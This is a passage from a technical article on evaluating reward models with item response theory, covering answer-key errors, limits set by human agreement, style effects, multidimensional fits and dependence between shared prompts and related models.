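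If a fraction e of answer keys is flipped at random, a reward model with true accuracy p has an expected measured accuracy of p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. The flips therefore multiply the expected gaps between reward models by 1 − 2e but leave their expected order unchanged. With 3% of keys flipped, true accuracies of 98% and 96% become 95.1% and 93.2%. On best-of-four items, a reward model that picks a wrong response has only a one-in-three chance of matching a randomly misplaced key, so the last term becomes (1 − p)e/3.

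Errors that follow a pattern are more harmful. Suppose 3% of keys wrongly favour the longer response. Reward model A always picks the better response, so it scores 97%. Reward model B picks the longer response on those items and the better response on 99% of the others. It scores 99%, ahead of A, although its true accuracy is 96%.

### How often people agree

Agreement between people depends heavily on the material. *AttuneBench* (2026) tests language models on emotional conversations. Its three annotators agreed on an average of 57.6% of pairwise choices, and one pair agreed on just 49.1%. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, more often on law and science than on the arts or daily life. In *TaP* (2025), agreement was nearly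 80% on 300 pairs of responses from two language models.

People also sometimes disagree with their own earlier judgments. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a test in which ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. When they had first called one response only slightly better, they preferred it again in 17 of 29 comparisons, which is hard to distinguish from chance. In the other 46 comparisons, they preferred the same response about 74% of the time.

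How often people agree limits how well any reward model can match an answer key that records one person's choice per pair. Let m be the share of people who prefer the more popular response in a pair. Two people then agree with probability m² + (1 − m)², and a reward model that always picks the popular response matches one person's choice with probability m. For the research reports, if m is the same for every pair, 71.4% agreement implies that m, and therefore the best possible accuracy, is about 83%. But experts would also agree 71.4% of the time if they split evenly on 57% of the pairs and agreed completely on the rest, and the best possible accuracy would then be only 71.4%. Every other mixture gives a best possible accuracy between these two figures.

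| Judgments | Agreement | Highest possible accuracy against a single choice |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional conversations, two people | 57.6% | 58–69% |
| Same person, three days apart | 68.0% | 68–80% |
| Research reports, two experts | 71.4% | 71–83% |
| Responses from two language models, two people | about 80% | 80–89% |

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* treats 71.4% as a practical upper bound for models trained on its labels. This is correct only if all the disagreement among experts comes from evenly split pairs. If experts sometimes make mistakes on pairs where most of them agree, a reward model could score considerably higher.

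The human part of Preference Proxy Evaluations has only one vote per pair, so mistakes can't be distinguished from minority preferences. Frick and colleagues argue that collecting votes from many people reduces the effect of noise in individual labels. A large sample makes a reward model's score more stable, but it does not raise the highest score the model can reach.

Label noise matters less in training data than in a benchmark, because training errors partly average out over many examples, whereas each benchmark label decides a mark. Estimates of noise in training data vary widely. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, a program that looks for probable label errors, on five datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the samples in PKU-SafeRLHF, 39.0% in HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP. The highest figures are unlikely to be true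 error rates, since if nearly half the labels were flipped at random, they would contain almost no information. These figures may mostly reflect preferences that are hard to predict from the text.

### A ceiling for each item

A wrong key turns an item's response curve upside down. If the probability of ranking a pair correctly rises from 1/2 for the weakest models to 1 for the strongest, the probability of matching a reversed key falls from 1/2 to 0. The Rasch model can't accommodate this because it requires every item to put the models in the same order.

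The four-parameter model, which Barton and Lord introduced in 1981, can describe both curves. It adds a ceiling d_i, the probability that an extremely able model matches the key:

P(match) = c_i + (d_i − c_i) logistic( a_i (θ_m − b_i) ).

With c_i = 1/2 and d_i = 1, this is the three-parameter curve with the floor for pairs. With d_i = 0 instead, it is the upside-down curve, which falls from c_i at low ability to 0 at high ability. If the discrimination is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty matches the wrong key 25% of the time, and a model whose ability is two units higher matches it 6% of the time. For a best-of-four item with a wrong key, the curve falls from 1/4 to 0.

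When neither response in a pair is better, strong models might split evenly, which would give a flat curve near 1/2. The curve is less informative about differences in taste. Strong language models may all prefer a plain slogan to a poetic one, or the reverse, but their agreement would not show which slogan people prefer.

### Forcing the ceiling to 0 and to 1

Land and Bikel used this difference between rising and falling curves to look for wrong keys. They ran 114 models from 2023 to 2026, including six dedicated reward models, on 20,986 items. To avoid near-duplicates, they chose the models so that no two had marks correlated at 0.8 or above. The items came from four preference benchmarks (RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench) and three factual ones (GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, and multiple-choice versions of the mathematics tests MATH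 and GSM8K). Land also co-authored RewardBench 2.

Land and Bikel first dropped 137 items on which the most common answer was a tie or invalid. They also dropped 1,685 items on which every generative model gave the same answer, because fitting a curve requires some variation between models. These 1,685 include 27 on which every generative model disagreed with the key. Land and Bikel inspected the 27 by hand and judged most of them mislabelled.

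Fitting abilities and all four item parameters at once would involve about 80,000 parameters, with many false optima. They therefore fitted the remaining 19,164 items in two stages:

1. They estimated the models' abilities from 16,300 items on which success had a correlation above 0.2 with accuracy on the rest of the same subset. They fixed the floor at chance level and the ceiling at 1, and gave all items in a subset the same discrimination.
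2. They held the abilities fixed and fitted each of the 19,164 items separately, with all four item parameters free within set limits.

The fitted ceilings turned out to be a poor way to rank suspicious items. More than 12,000 were above 0.999, so they could not be told apart, and the fit sometimes settled on the wrong solution. One mislabelled item in RewardBench 2 had a fitted ceiling of 0.73. Land and Bikel therefore fitted each item twice more, with the ceiling forced to 0 and then to 1, and left the other three parameters free. Their indicator is the difference

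Δℓ = (average log-likelihood with ceiling 0) − (average log-likelihood with ceiling 1).

Suppose the weaker half of the 114 models match an item's key 50% of the time and the stronger half match it 10% of the time. With a ceiling of 0, the curve can follow this fall, and the average log-likelihood is −0.51. With a ceiling of 1, the curve can't fall, so the best fit is flat at 30% and the average is −0.61. The indicator is then 0.10. Over 114 independent marks, this difference makes the observed results about 100,000 times as probable under the falling curve as under the flat one. If the stronger half matched the key 90% of the time instead, the indicator would be −0.10.

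Land and Bikel also tested whether the model could predict hidden marks. They hid 10% of the marks, refitted the model and compared its predictions with those of a baseline that used only each item's pass rate. The model gave the hidden marks a geometric mean probability of 76%, compared with 71% for the baseline.

### Precision and the alternatives

To test the indicator, Land and Bikel used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to check the answer keys. They gave it each item along with arguments from up to three strong models on each side, and it labelled the key correct, wrong or subjective. They assumed that all the GPQA keys were correct, since checking them takes expert knowledge.

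Excluding subjective items, 95% of the 200 items with the highest indicator values had wrong keys by this standard. Of the 874 items with a positive value, 81% were wrong or subjective, compared with 3% of the other items. There are over 18,000 other items, so that 3% is roughly 550 items, and the indicator catches only a little more than half of the items that GPT-5.4 judged wrong or subjective.

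The table compares it with other ways to rank the same items. Average precision is the mean of the precision at each wrong key's position in the ranking, so it also reflects how well a method finds the less obvious errors.

| Method | Precision in top 100 | Precision in top 200 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced ceilings | 98.0% | 95.0% | 0.843 |
| Disagreement among the ten ablest models | 89.0% | 91.5% | 0.761 |
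| Supervised classifier using the four fitted parameters | 93.0% | 90.0% | 0.717 |
| Low fitted ceiling | 95.0% | 87.0% | 0.703 |
| Low correlation with the rest of the subset | 98.0% | 88.0% | 0.694 |
| GLAD | 94.0% | 81.5% | 0.622 |
| Disagreement weighted by ability | 86.0% | 80.5% | 0.620 |
| Disagreement among all models | 80.0% | 73.5% | 0.533 |

GLAD, the model of labellers and images by Whitehill and colleagues, in effect infers the correct label by a vote weighted by ability. This is probably why its average precision is almost the same as that of weighted disagreement. A vote can wrongly flag a hard item as mislabelled, because most models may get it wrong while only the best get it right. The forced-ceiling comparison avoids this error because it uses whether success rises or falls with ability.

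Counting how many of the ten strongest models disagree with the key comes fairly close, though, because most of the evidence that a key is wrong is that strong models reject it. An analyst who wants a short list for manual review could start with that count.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong et al., 2025) flags items whose marks correlate negatively with marks on other items. If success on every item depends on a single ability and becomes more likely as that ability rises, marks on different items should not correlate negatively across models. Reversing the key to a pair swaps its 1s and 0s, which reverses the sign of the item's correlation with every other item. An item that should correlate at 0.3 with the total on the others will then correlate at −0.3.

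This approach needs no fitted curve. The most similar method in Land and Bikel's comparison is low correlation with the rest of the subset, which does as well as the forced ceilings in the top 100 and worse after that. A correlation near zero can have several causes, including an item so hard that nearly every model guesses. Correlations are also unreliable with few test-takers. With the 19 judges in Stanford's JudgeBench data, an item with a true correlation of 0.2 would show a negative correlation about one time in five, compared with about one time in 70 with 114 models.

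Both methods can also flag a correct key as wrong when an item measures a second ability. If reward models differ mainly in how strongly they favor refusals, as UltraRM-13b and Qwen1.5-14B-Chat did, and most requests in a set are harmless, scores on the dangerous requests will correlate negatively with the total score even though their keys are correct.

### Where the wrong keys come from

Land and Bikel manually reviewed every item with an indicator value above 0.05, except those in GPQA, and found three main sources of error.

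Wrong answer keys most commonly come from a construction rule that marks a response as correct because it satisfies the rule, even if it isn't the better response. For example, one RM-Bench prompt asks for a program that finds the elements two arrays have in common. The chosen response, which was shortened to make the concise version, restates the task in one sentence and contains no code, while the rejected response contains a working program.

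Other errors come from older datasets. One JudgeBench item is a question about how far a hawk's dropped prey travels along a curved path. The correct answer is 209.1 metres, but the key in MMLU-Pro, the exam collection that supplied the question, is 198.7. JudgeBench copied this key, so it labels a response with the answer 198.7 as better than one with 202.7, although both are wrong.

The remaining items have no single best answer. Another JudgeBench question asks for the most common way a virus kills a cell. The key is programmed cell death, but the options MMLU-Pro added include the cell bursting, which textbooks support equally well.

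The share of items with a positive indicator value varies widely between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Items in the fit | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,126 | 86 | 4.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,373 | 139 | 10.1% |
| RM-Bench | 9,102 | 596 | 6.5% |
| JudgeBench | 241 | 21 | 8.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 165 | 6 | 3.6% |
| MATH, multiple choice | 4,861 | 21 | 0.4% |
| GSM8K, multiple choice | 1,296 | 5 | 0.4% |

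In RewardBench 2, the share is highest for precise instructions, at 21%. In RM-Bench, it reaches 32% for the hard chat comparisons, where the wrong response is the more elaborate one. Some of these keys are clearly wrong, such as one that ranks a one-sentence summary of a recipe above the full recipe. But the same pattern would appear if strong models shared a preference for elaborate responses, which these comparisons are meant to expose. Land and Bikel's prompt for the generative models also listed level of detail among the qualities to reward, although it told them to ignore length. The 32% therefore probably includes both wrong keys and correct keys that the models failed to match.

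### What the fit suggests about reward models

Land and Bikel next held the item parameters fixed and estimated a separate ability for each model on each subset. Compared with their own averages, the six reward models did better on preference items, especially in RewardBench 2 and the safety part of RM-Bench, and worse on the factual mathematics questions. The differences were typically 0.2 to 0.5, on a scale where abilities have a standard deviation of 1. Six models is a small sample, but the direction is plausible because developers train reward models to compare responses, not to answer exam questions.

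On the flagged preference items, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter V2 reward model, which led the RewardBench 2 results in 2025, matched the key 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. A judge that always recognised the better response would match almost none of the wrong keys. If the 40-point gap also holds within RewardBench 2, where a tenth of the fitted items are flagged, it adds about four points to the model's accuracy there. However, the 842 flagged preference items amount to fewer independent cases, because 596 come from RM-Bench, which repeats some errors across several style versions of one prompt.

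Two explanations are likely. The model may have seen benchmark items in training (contamination), since Skywork trained it on 40 million preference pairs drawn from public datasets. Or its developers may have fitted it too closely to the benchmarks (over-optimisation), for example by generating training data that resembled them or by keeping whichever version scored best. Both would make the model match wrong keys, so they produce the same pattern in the response matrix. Skywork has not released the V2 training data, so outsiders can't search it for the flagged items.

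The model could also have learned the faulty rule that produced the keys, such as favouring any response that technically meets a constraint. New items built by the old rules would help to test this, because a model that had learned the rule would still match the wrong keys, unlike one that had memorised particular items.

### How independent is the evidence?

Land and Bikel's study relies on strong models' judgments twice. Its indicator is high when strong models reject a key, and the label that confirms the error comes from another strong model that has read such models' arguments. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models left the ranking almost unchanged (a rank correlation of 0.999) and kept precision in the top 100 at 98%. GPT-5.4's own marks therefore did not drive the result, but strong models may still share a bias. In *TaP*, language models agreed with one another on more than 90% of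 pairs, while agreement between people approached 80%, so ten models that reject a key may provide far fewer than ten independent judgments.

The hand review is a partial check. It confirmed many errors but showed that GPT-5.4 sometimes endorsed a key where "subjective" would have been more accurate. The 95% figure still comes from GPT-5.4's labels, not people's.

GPQA shows how the indicator can fail. Each question entered the set only after two experts had independently answered it correctly, so Land and Bikel treat the six flagged items as false alarms. On these items, weaker models seem to guess while stronger ones converge on the same plausible wrong answer, which produces the same pattern of marks as a wrong key. Land and Bikel therefore recommend using the ranking to decide which items to review rather than to change keys automatically.

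The panel also consists almost entirely of generative models. Analysts could repeat the study on Stanford's RewardBench 2 data, which cover 188 reward models. That would be enough models, since precision in the top 100 stayed at 97% with 57 models and fell to 90% with 29 and 71% with seven. But many reward models are closely related, so these 188 might provide less independent evidence than 188 unrelated models would.

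An earlier human check seems to contradict the audit. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, took 50 of the RewardBench items that their ten best reward models most often got wrong. Three senior doctoral students in natural language processing judged each item, and the majority agreed with the key on 49 of the 50.

Part of the difference is sampling error. One disagreement in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%, and the audit flagged only 4% of the RewardBench items it fitted. It also flagged a smaller share of items in RewardBench than in the other three preference benchmarks, so a good result on RewardBench is weak evidence about RM-Bench or RewardBench 2.

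Ahrabian and colleagues chose items on which their reward models disagreed with the answer key, so their sample should contain more wrong keys than a random sample would. Suppose that 3% of keys are wrong, and that a reward model disagrees with 62% of those (as the peers in Land and Bikel's study did) and 12% of the rest. About 14% of its disagreements would then involve wrong keys, or seven in a sample of 50.

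The choice of reward models may explain why the annotators found only one error. Ahrabian and colleagues used models with at most about 10 billion parameters, all trained on closely related versions of one dataset. Such models probably share many real mistakes, which would account for most of the items that all of them miss. Land and Bikel's indicator instead selects items that the strongest models reject more often than weak ones do. The annotators may also have overlooked some errors. One flagged item depends on which pigments occur in lichens, and a computer scientist could easily accept the wrong answer. Subject experts could settle the matter by judging the 86 flagged RewardBench items without seeing the key or the models' arguments.

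## Several abilities, style and shared responses

Even when the answer key is correct, a reward model may rank a pair wrongly because it rewards the style of the rejected response. A measurement model with a single ability can't describe this, since it lets reward models differ only in how well they detect quality. It also treats every item as independent evidence, although many benchmarks use the same prompt or response in several items.

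### Separate weights for quality and style

The multiplicative model made the chance of a correct ranking Φ(a_m d_i), where a_m is the ability of reward model m and d_i is the quality gap in triplet i. Style adds a second term:

P(correct) = Φ( a_m d_i + w_m s_i ).

The style gap s_i is how much longer or more elaborate the chosen response is than the rejected one, so it is negative when the rejected response is longer. Each reward model m has a style weight w_m, which is negative if the model favours short answers.

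Suppose a reward model has a quality weight of 1 and a style weight of 0.5, and the quality gap in a triplet is 0.5.

| Style gap | Value inside Φ | Chance of a correct ranking |
|---|---|---|
| +2 (chosen response longer) | 1.5 | 93% |
| 0 (equal length) | 0.5 | 69% |
| −2 (rejected response longer) | −0.5 | 31% |

If the model had no style preference, the chance would be 69% in every row. The chance falls below 50% when the rejected response's style advantage, multiplied by the style weight, exceeds the quality term. Doubling the quality weight would raise the last row only to 50%. In the Schrödinger's cat example from RM-Bench, the correct word added about 0.01 to URM-LLaMa-3-8B's score, while the extra clause added 0.19.

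Many benchmarks can't separate the weights on quality and style. For example, if the style gap were always twice the quality gap, the value inside Φ would be (a_m + 2w_m)d_i, and we could estimate only the sum a_m + 2w_m from the marks. RM-Bench avoids this problem by pairing the same content with style gaps in both directions. If we convert the easy and hard accuracies with Φ⁻¹, half the sum of the converted values estimates the quality term and half their difference estimates the style term. The accuracies below come from Liu, Yao and colleagues.

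| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Quality term | Style term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| BTRM_Qwen2_7b_0613 | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 0.35 | −0.16 |

The normal comparisons test the model, because the style term should be zero there. The quality terms predict normal accuracies of 72%, 70%, 68% and 64%, all two to four points too low. Unequal style gaps would make the predictions too low, so the model is a reasonable first approximation.

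The overall figures also hide differences between domains. The Skywork model's hard accuracy is 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code, so it averages about 64% in chat and safety. The style term includes some content, since shortening a response can remove part of the answer, as it did in many of the items Land and Bikel flagged.

A reward model that outputs separate scores for different attributes may not measure those attributes separately. Nemotron-340B-Reward gives one score for correctness and another for verbosity. Liu, Yao and colleagues found that its correctness scores clearly separated right from wrong responses only in the safety domain. In mathematics and code, the scores of the two groups overlapped heavily.

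### One ability or several?

Quality itself may have several parts. Multidimensional item response theory gives each test-taker several abilities and each item a loading on each of them. With two abilities,

P(correct) = logistic( k_i1 θ_m1 + k_i2 θ_m2 − b_i ).

A high value on one ability can make up for a low value on the other. The two-attribute model has the same structure, with the reward model's weights as the abilities and the triplet's gaps as the loadings. Briggs warns in *An Introduction to Multidimensional IRT with mirt* that treating multidimensional data as one-dimensional can distort both the item parameters and the test-takers' scores.

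A single ability distinguishes very bad reward models from decent ones, but it explains much less of the variation among the decent ones. Malik and colleagues compared RewardBench 2, RewardBench, RM-Bench and the two parts of Preference Proxy Evaluations across 17 reward models and found correlations from 0.89 to 0.98. Three of the 17 were deliberately bad models trained on reversed labels. When these three are excluded from the published scores, the correlation between RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench falls from 0.96 to 0.78, and the correlation between RewardBench 2 and the human votes falls from 0.89 to 0.46.

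In RewardBench 2, scores on mathematics and Focus correlate at −0.51 across the 21 leading models in the main results. Without two Gemini judges that are strong in mathematics and weak on Focus, the correlation is 0.08. Choosing models by their overall score also lowers the correlations between domains, because a model with a weak domain makes the list only if it is strong elsewhere.

A controlled comparison is more convincing. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from five base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, using either the Tulu or the Skywork preference data. For all five, the best reward model trained on Skywork data scored lower on Factuality than its Tulu counterpart, by 11 points on average, and higher on Focus, by 15 points. A Rasch model can't reproduce this reversal, because it puts reward models in the same order on every item.

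An analyst may still use a single ability for some purposes. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) follows the usual textbook rule that one dominant factor is enough. A single ability would probably suffice for rejecting bad reward models, but not for choosing between one that is better on facts and one that is better at staying on topic.

### What multidimensional fits have found

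The largest recent fits use language models as test-takers. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) used results from 100 language models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions. It found two main dimensions without using information about what each benchmark was meant to measure. Ai2 interprets these dimensions as general reasoning and safety. BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated at 0.85 with the reasoning dimension and had almost no correlation with the safety dimension.

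None of the 16 benchmarks tests reward models, but the WildJailbreak result resembles one from RewardBench, which does. In WildJailbreak, the harmful prompts were more closely associated with safety and the harmless ones with general reasoning. In RewardBench, UltraRM-13b and Qwen1.5-14B-Chat had opposite results on dangerous and harmless requests.

BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of held-out answers, compared with 70% for a baseline that used each model's average on the benchmark. That baseline ignores item difficulty, so the gain doesn't establish that a second dimension was necessary. The plain average was slightly better at ranking models by their performance on held-out items. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) compares one-dimensional and multidimensional models more directly. Its multidimensional model has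 one general ability that affects every item plus several further abilities. Given 16 answers from a new language model, it predicted that language model's accuracy on 112 unseen tasks with an average error below 7 percentage points, and it outperformed a one-dimensional model.

The dimensions in such a fit have no natural names or directions. Replacing two abilities with their sum and difference, and adjusting the loadings to match, leaves every prediction unchanged. The sign is also arbitrary. In Ai2's table, HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, has a correlation of −0.90 with "safety", presumably because high values on that dimension mean less safe behaviour. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) concludes from its own fit to HarmBench that one dimension is too few, but that the fit doesn't show what the additional dimensions represent.

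An analyst can avoid some of this ambiguity by deciding in advance which abilities each item may depend on. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) did this for mathematics, with 35 abilities and a table linking them to items. For RewardBench 2, a natural choice would be one general ability plus one for each domain. Stanford's data on 188 reward models would allow such a fit. The closest existing analysis of reward models seems to be by Land and Bikel, who estimated a separate ability for each of six reward models on each subset.

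### Predicting difficulty from an item's features

Instead of estimating every difficulty separately, an analyst can predict it from what is known about the item. The psychologist Gerhard Fischer introduced the basic version, the linear logistic test model, in 1973. For triplets, it might be

b_i = β₀ + β₁ × (extra length of the rejected response) + β₂ × (1 if the domain is mathematics) + β₃ × (1 if one language model wrote both responses) + e_i,

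where e_i is the part of the difficulty that the features don't explain. Fischer's original model omitted e_i, which amounts to assuming that the features explain everything. Suppose that an extra 100 tokens in the rejected response raise difficulty by 0.4. A reward model that would otherwise rank the triplet correctly 73% of the time then does so 65% of the time.

This approach can predict the difficulty of a triplet that no reward model has seen, and it needs only a few coefficients for thousands of items. But it gives every reward model the same length effect. SOLAR and BTRM_Qwen2 have opposite style preferences, and averaging them would hide both. Letting the coefficient vary between reward models fixes this. The coefficient is then the style weight w_m again, now applied to a measured style gap.

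Features are also often correlated. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) predicts language models' choices from features such as an item's length and whether it came first. The paper notes that such a regression can shift weight between highly correlated features. If longer responses in a benchmark also contain more Markdown, the coefficients for length and Markdown may be unreliable even when their combined effect is clear.

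*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends item factor analysis, which groups items whose scores vary together, as a check for irrelevant influences such as formatting. In a reward model benchmark, a factor that separates items with longer chosen responses from items with longer rejected responses would strongly suggest a style effect.

### Why shared responses are not separate evidence

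Two triplets with the same chosen response violate local independence, because a reward model that happens to score that response too high is more likely than others of equal ability to rank both triplets correctly.

Under the normal-noise model, if the chosen response's expected score is one standard deviation above that of each of two rejected responses, a reward model ranks each of the two triplets correctly 76% of the time. With ability held fixed, its chance of ranking the second triplet correctly is 83% if it ranked the first correctly and 53% if it did not.

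A shared prompt can also create dependence when the responses are different. If a reward model has learned that Schrödinger's cat illustrates entanglement, it will tend to get every comparison on that point wrong, however the responses are worded.

For a scalar reward model, all the marks from one prompt with n responses depend on only n − 1 independent score differences.

| Items made from one prompt | Marks | Independent score differences |
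|---|---|---|
| Best-of-four item | 1 | 3 |
| The same item split into three pairs | 3 | 3 |
| Every pair among four responses | 6 | 3 |
| Three-by-three style grid | 9 | 5 |
| Every pair of 8 right and 24 wrong responses | 192 | 31 |

When marks come from comparing scores, some combinations are impossible. Six unrelated right-or-wrong marks could form 64 patterns, but the six comparisons among four scores can form only 24, one for each order of the scores. A style grid compares three chosen responses with three rejected ones, and its nine marks can form only 230 of 512 patterns. For example, if one chosen response beats only the first of two rejected responses, another can't beat only the second, because each rejected response would then have to score above the other. A generative judge that compares pairs directly can give inconsistent results, so every pattern is possible, but its marks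 may still be related.

The nine comparisons in each RM-Bench grid provide less evidence about accuracy than nine independent comparisons would, because they reuse the same responses. If each response has its own independent error and every comparison has a 76% chance of success, the average of the nine results is about as precise as the average of four independent results. The three versions of each response share most of their content, so their errors are probably related too. If the three versions had identical errors and style had no effect, all nine results would be the same and would provide only as much evidence as one. The 11,943 comparisons in RM-Bench therefore provide as much evidence as somewhere between 1,327 and about 5,300 independent ones.

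Researchers can test for this dependence with Q₃, a statistic that Wendy Yen proposed in 1984. After fitting a measurement model, they subtract the predicted probability from each mark and correlate the residuals for two items across test-takers. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) applies this to pairs of grading criteria, using judgments of 48 responses per prompt. It leaves both criteria out when estimating each response's quality. Then it simulates data in which local independence holds and flags real pairs whose Q₃ is larger than that of 95% of the simulated pairs.

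For a reward model benchmark, the items would take the place of the criteria, and the reward models that of the responses. The number of reward models matters because chance alone gives correlations of about 0.24 in size with 19 models and 0.08 with 149.

### Testlets

A testlet is a group of items that share material, such as several questions about one reading passage. Howard Wainer and Gerald Kiely introduced the term in 1987. For reward models, a testlet would consist of all the comparisons made from one prompt. A simple testlet model adds a term to the Rasch model:

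P(correct) = logistic( θ_m − b_i + g_mt ).

The term g_mt is how much better or worse reward model m does on prompt t than expected from its ability. The analyst treats these terms as draws from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and estimates the distribution's variance. A variance of zero would mean that the shared prompt made no difference.

If a reward model would rank a comparison correctly 73% of the time and the standard deviation of g is 1, a prompt that suits the reward model one standard deviation better than average raises this to 88%, and one that suits it one standard deviation worse lowers it to 50%. All the comparisons from that prompt shift together, so under the measurement model they are no longer independent evidence of ability. According to R-universe's *mirt* page, the mirt software can fit such data with bifactor models, in which each item depends on a general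 ability and a second ability specific to its group of items.

The simple testlet model shifts every comparison in a grid by the same amount in log-odds, but a style preference helps with the easy comparisons and hurts with the hard ones, so the analyst needs to include the style weight as well. The model also can't produce the negative dependence that arises when one response is the winner in one pair and the loser in another. Scoring that response too high helps with the first pair and hurts with the second. This could occur with middling responses in RMB, which builds pairs from graded responses.

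Another option is to give the whole testlet a single right-or-wrong score, as a best-of-four item does. This removes the dependence between comparisons that share a prompt, but it no longer distinguishes a reward model that ranks the correct response above two wrong ones from a model that ranks it above none.

### Forced-choice questionnaires

Anna Brown and Alberto Maydeu-Olivares solved a closely related problem for personality questionnaires in 2011. In a forced-choice questionnaire, a person might have to decide whether "I keep my desk tidy" or "I enjoy meeting new people" describes them better. Their Thurstonian item response model gives each statement a utility for each person, which depends on one of the person's traits plus an error. The person picks the statement with the higher utility:

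P(i over k) = Φ( (μ_i − μ_k + λ_i η_a − λ_k η_b) / √(ψ_i² + ψ_k²) ).

Here μ is a statement's average appeal, η_a and η_b are the person's levels on the two traits, λ is how strongly each statement reflects its trait, and ψ² is the error variance. If a person ranks four statements, the analyst converts the ranking into six pairwise choices. Each error belongs to a statement rather than to a pair, so the model automatically correlates choices that share a statement, positively or negatively as required.

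This part carries over directly to reward models. The score that reward model m gives to response j becomes

r_mj = μ_j + a_m q_j + w_m s_j + e_mj,

where q_j and s_j are the response's quality and style, and μ_j is whatever else makes its score high or low for all reward models. Subtracting two such scores gives the two-attribute model again, with a shared error wherever two pairs share a response. The correction for redundant choices carries over too. Four responses give six choices, but some of the statistics calculated from those choices follow from the others, and a test of fit has to allow for this.

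Traits do not mean the same thing for reward models as they do for questionnaires. A questionnaire has no answer key, so someone who prefers a tidy desk to new people hasn't made a mistake, whereas a reward model that prefers the obtuse triangle has. An analyst who dropped the answer key and looked for the trait that best explained the choices might find a preference for length and mistake it for ability. The measurement model must therefore include the key, which identifies the higher-quality response. It is best to record each choice as "first response" or "second response" and include the key separately as information about the responses, because a right-or-wrong mark combines the choice with the key.

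Three other differences matter in practice:

- Psychologists usually write each statement to reflect one known trait, whereas a response to a prompt combines correctness, length, tone and much else.
- A person's utilities are hidden, but a scalar reward model reports its scores. An analyst can study them directly after putting each reward model's scores on a common scale.
- Questionnaire studies often have hundreds or thousands of unrelated respondents. Reward model benchmarks have far fewer test-takers, many of them closely related.

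### Modelling choices without marking them

Some questions about judges can be studied without an answer key. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Preference Dissection* dataset records which of two replies about 32 AI judges each preferred on 5,239 items. The judges are the test-takers, and the lab has filtered out the human annotations. The page's legend still labels the cells "correct" and "incorrect", so users should check what a 1 means before fitting an ability model to the matrix.

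Choices like these suit a regression on the attributes of the responses:

P(judge m picks A over B) = logistic( Σ_k w_mk (x_Ak − x_Bk) ),

where x_Ak is how much of attribute k response A has. The weights describe what each judge rewards. Suppose that a judge has a weight of 1 for correctness and 0.8 for warmth. If response A is one unit more correct and B is two units warmer, the judge picks A only 35% of the time. This is the two-attribute model with more attributes, and the weight on correctness takes the place of ability.

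In one case, *JudgeProfile* (2026) asked 21 language models and seven people to compare two responses. All seven people judged response A warmer and response B more direct, and every language model that named a side on these attributes agreed. Yet the language models preferred A overall by 15 to 6, while the people preferred B by 4 to 3. The two groups may have weighed the attributes differently. The case illustrates why the weights matter, but it doesn't establish a general difference between language models and people, because the human majority was a single vote and response A breaks off before its end in the source data.

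*Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) fits the same kind of regression to people's scores, using a mixed-effects model that can separate variation between groups from a common effect. One more unit of reasoning and nuance multiplies the odds that a response gets the user's highest score by 2.8 (coefficient 1.04). In unguided conversations, the factor is about 2.2 (coefficient 0.77). A similar model for judges would estimate each attribute's average weight and each judge's departure from it.

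A developer can use such weights to see whether a reward model favours long, warm or cautious answers. To judge whether it should favour them, the analyst has to bring back an answer key or decide which weights are desirable.

### Related reward models

Shared prompts make the columns of the response matrix dependent. The rows are also dependent, because many reward models start from the same language model or learn from the same preference data.

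Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models, all built on either Llama or Gemma. They had each model score single words as answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively high, while the Gemma-based models favored words about relationships, such as "love". In an earlier study, the choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how differently the reward models ranked words. The contrast also appeared when Christian and colleagues trained reward models from both families with identical data and settings.

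Triplets in most benchmarks contain full responses rather than single words, and reward models slightly prefer full responses from their own base model. Malik and colleagues found this preference using responses from eight language models to 977 prompts, even among reward models with the same training data. A triplet whose chosen response came from a Llama model may therefore be easier for Llama-based reward models than for other reward models of equal ability.

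Dependence between test-takers makes item difficulties look more certain than they are. Suppose 16 related reward models tend to fail on the same items, so that the parts of their marks that ability and difficulty don't explain have a correlation of 0.5. Together, they provide about as much information about an item's difficulty as two unrelated models.

Choosing less similar models helps reduce shared responses. Land and Bikel excluded models whose scores were too highly correlated, though such a rule can also remove unrelated models that do poorly on the same items. Krumdick and colleagues point out that most of the thousands of models on the Open LLM Leaderboard derive from a small number of base models, so they collected 65 models from 26 organisations.

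An analyst who wants to keep all the reward models can add a family term to the measurement model:

P(correct) = logistic( θ_m − b_i + u_fi ),

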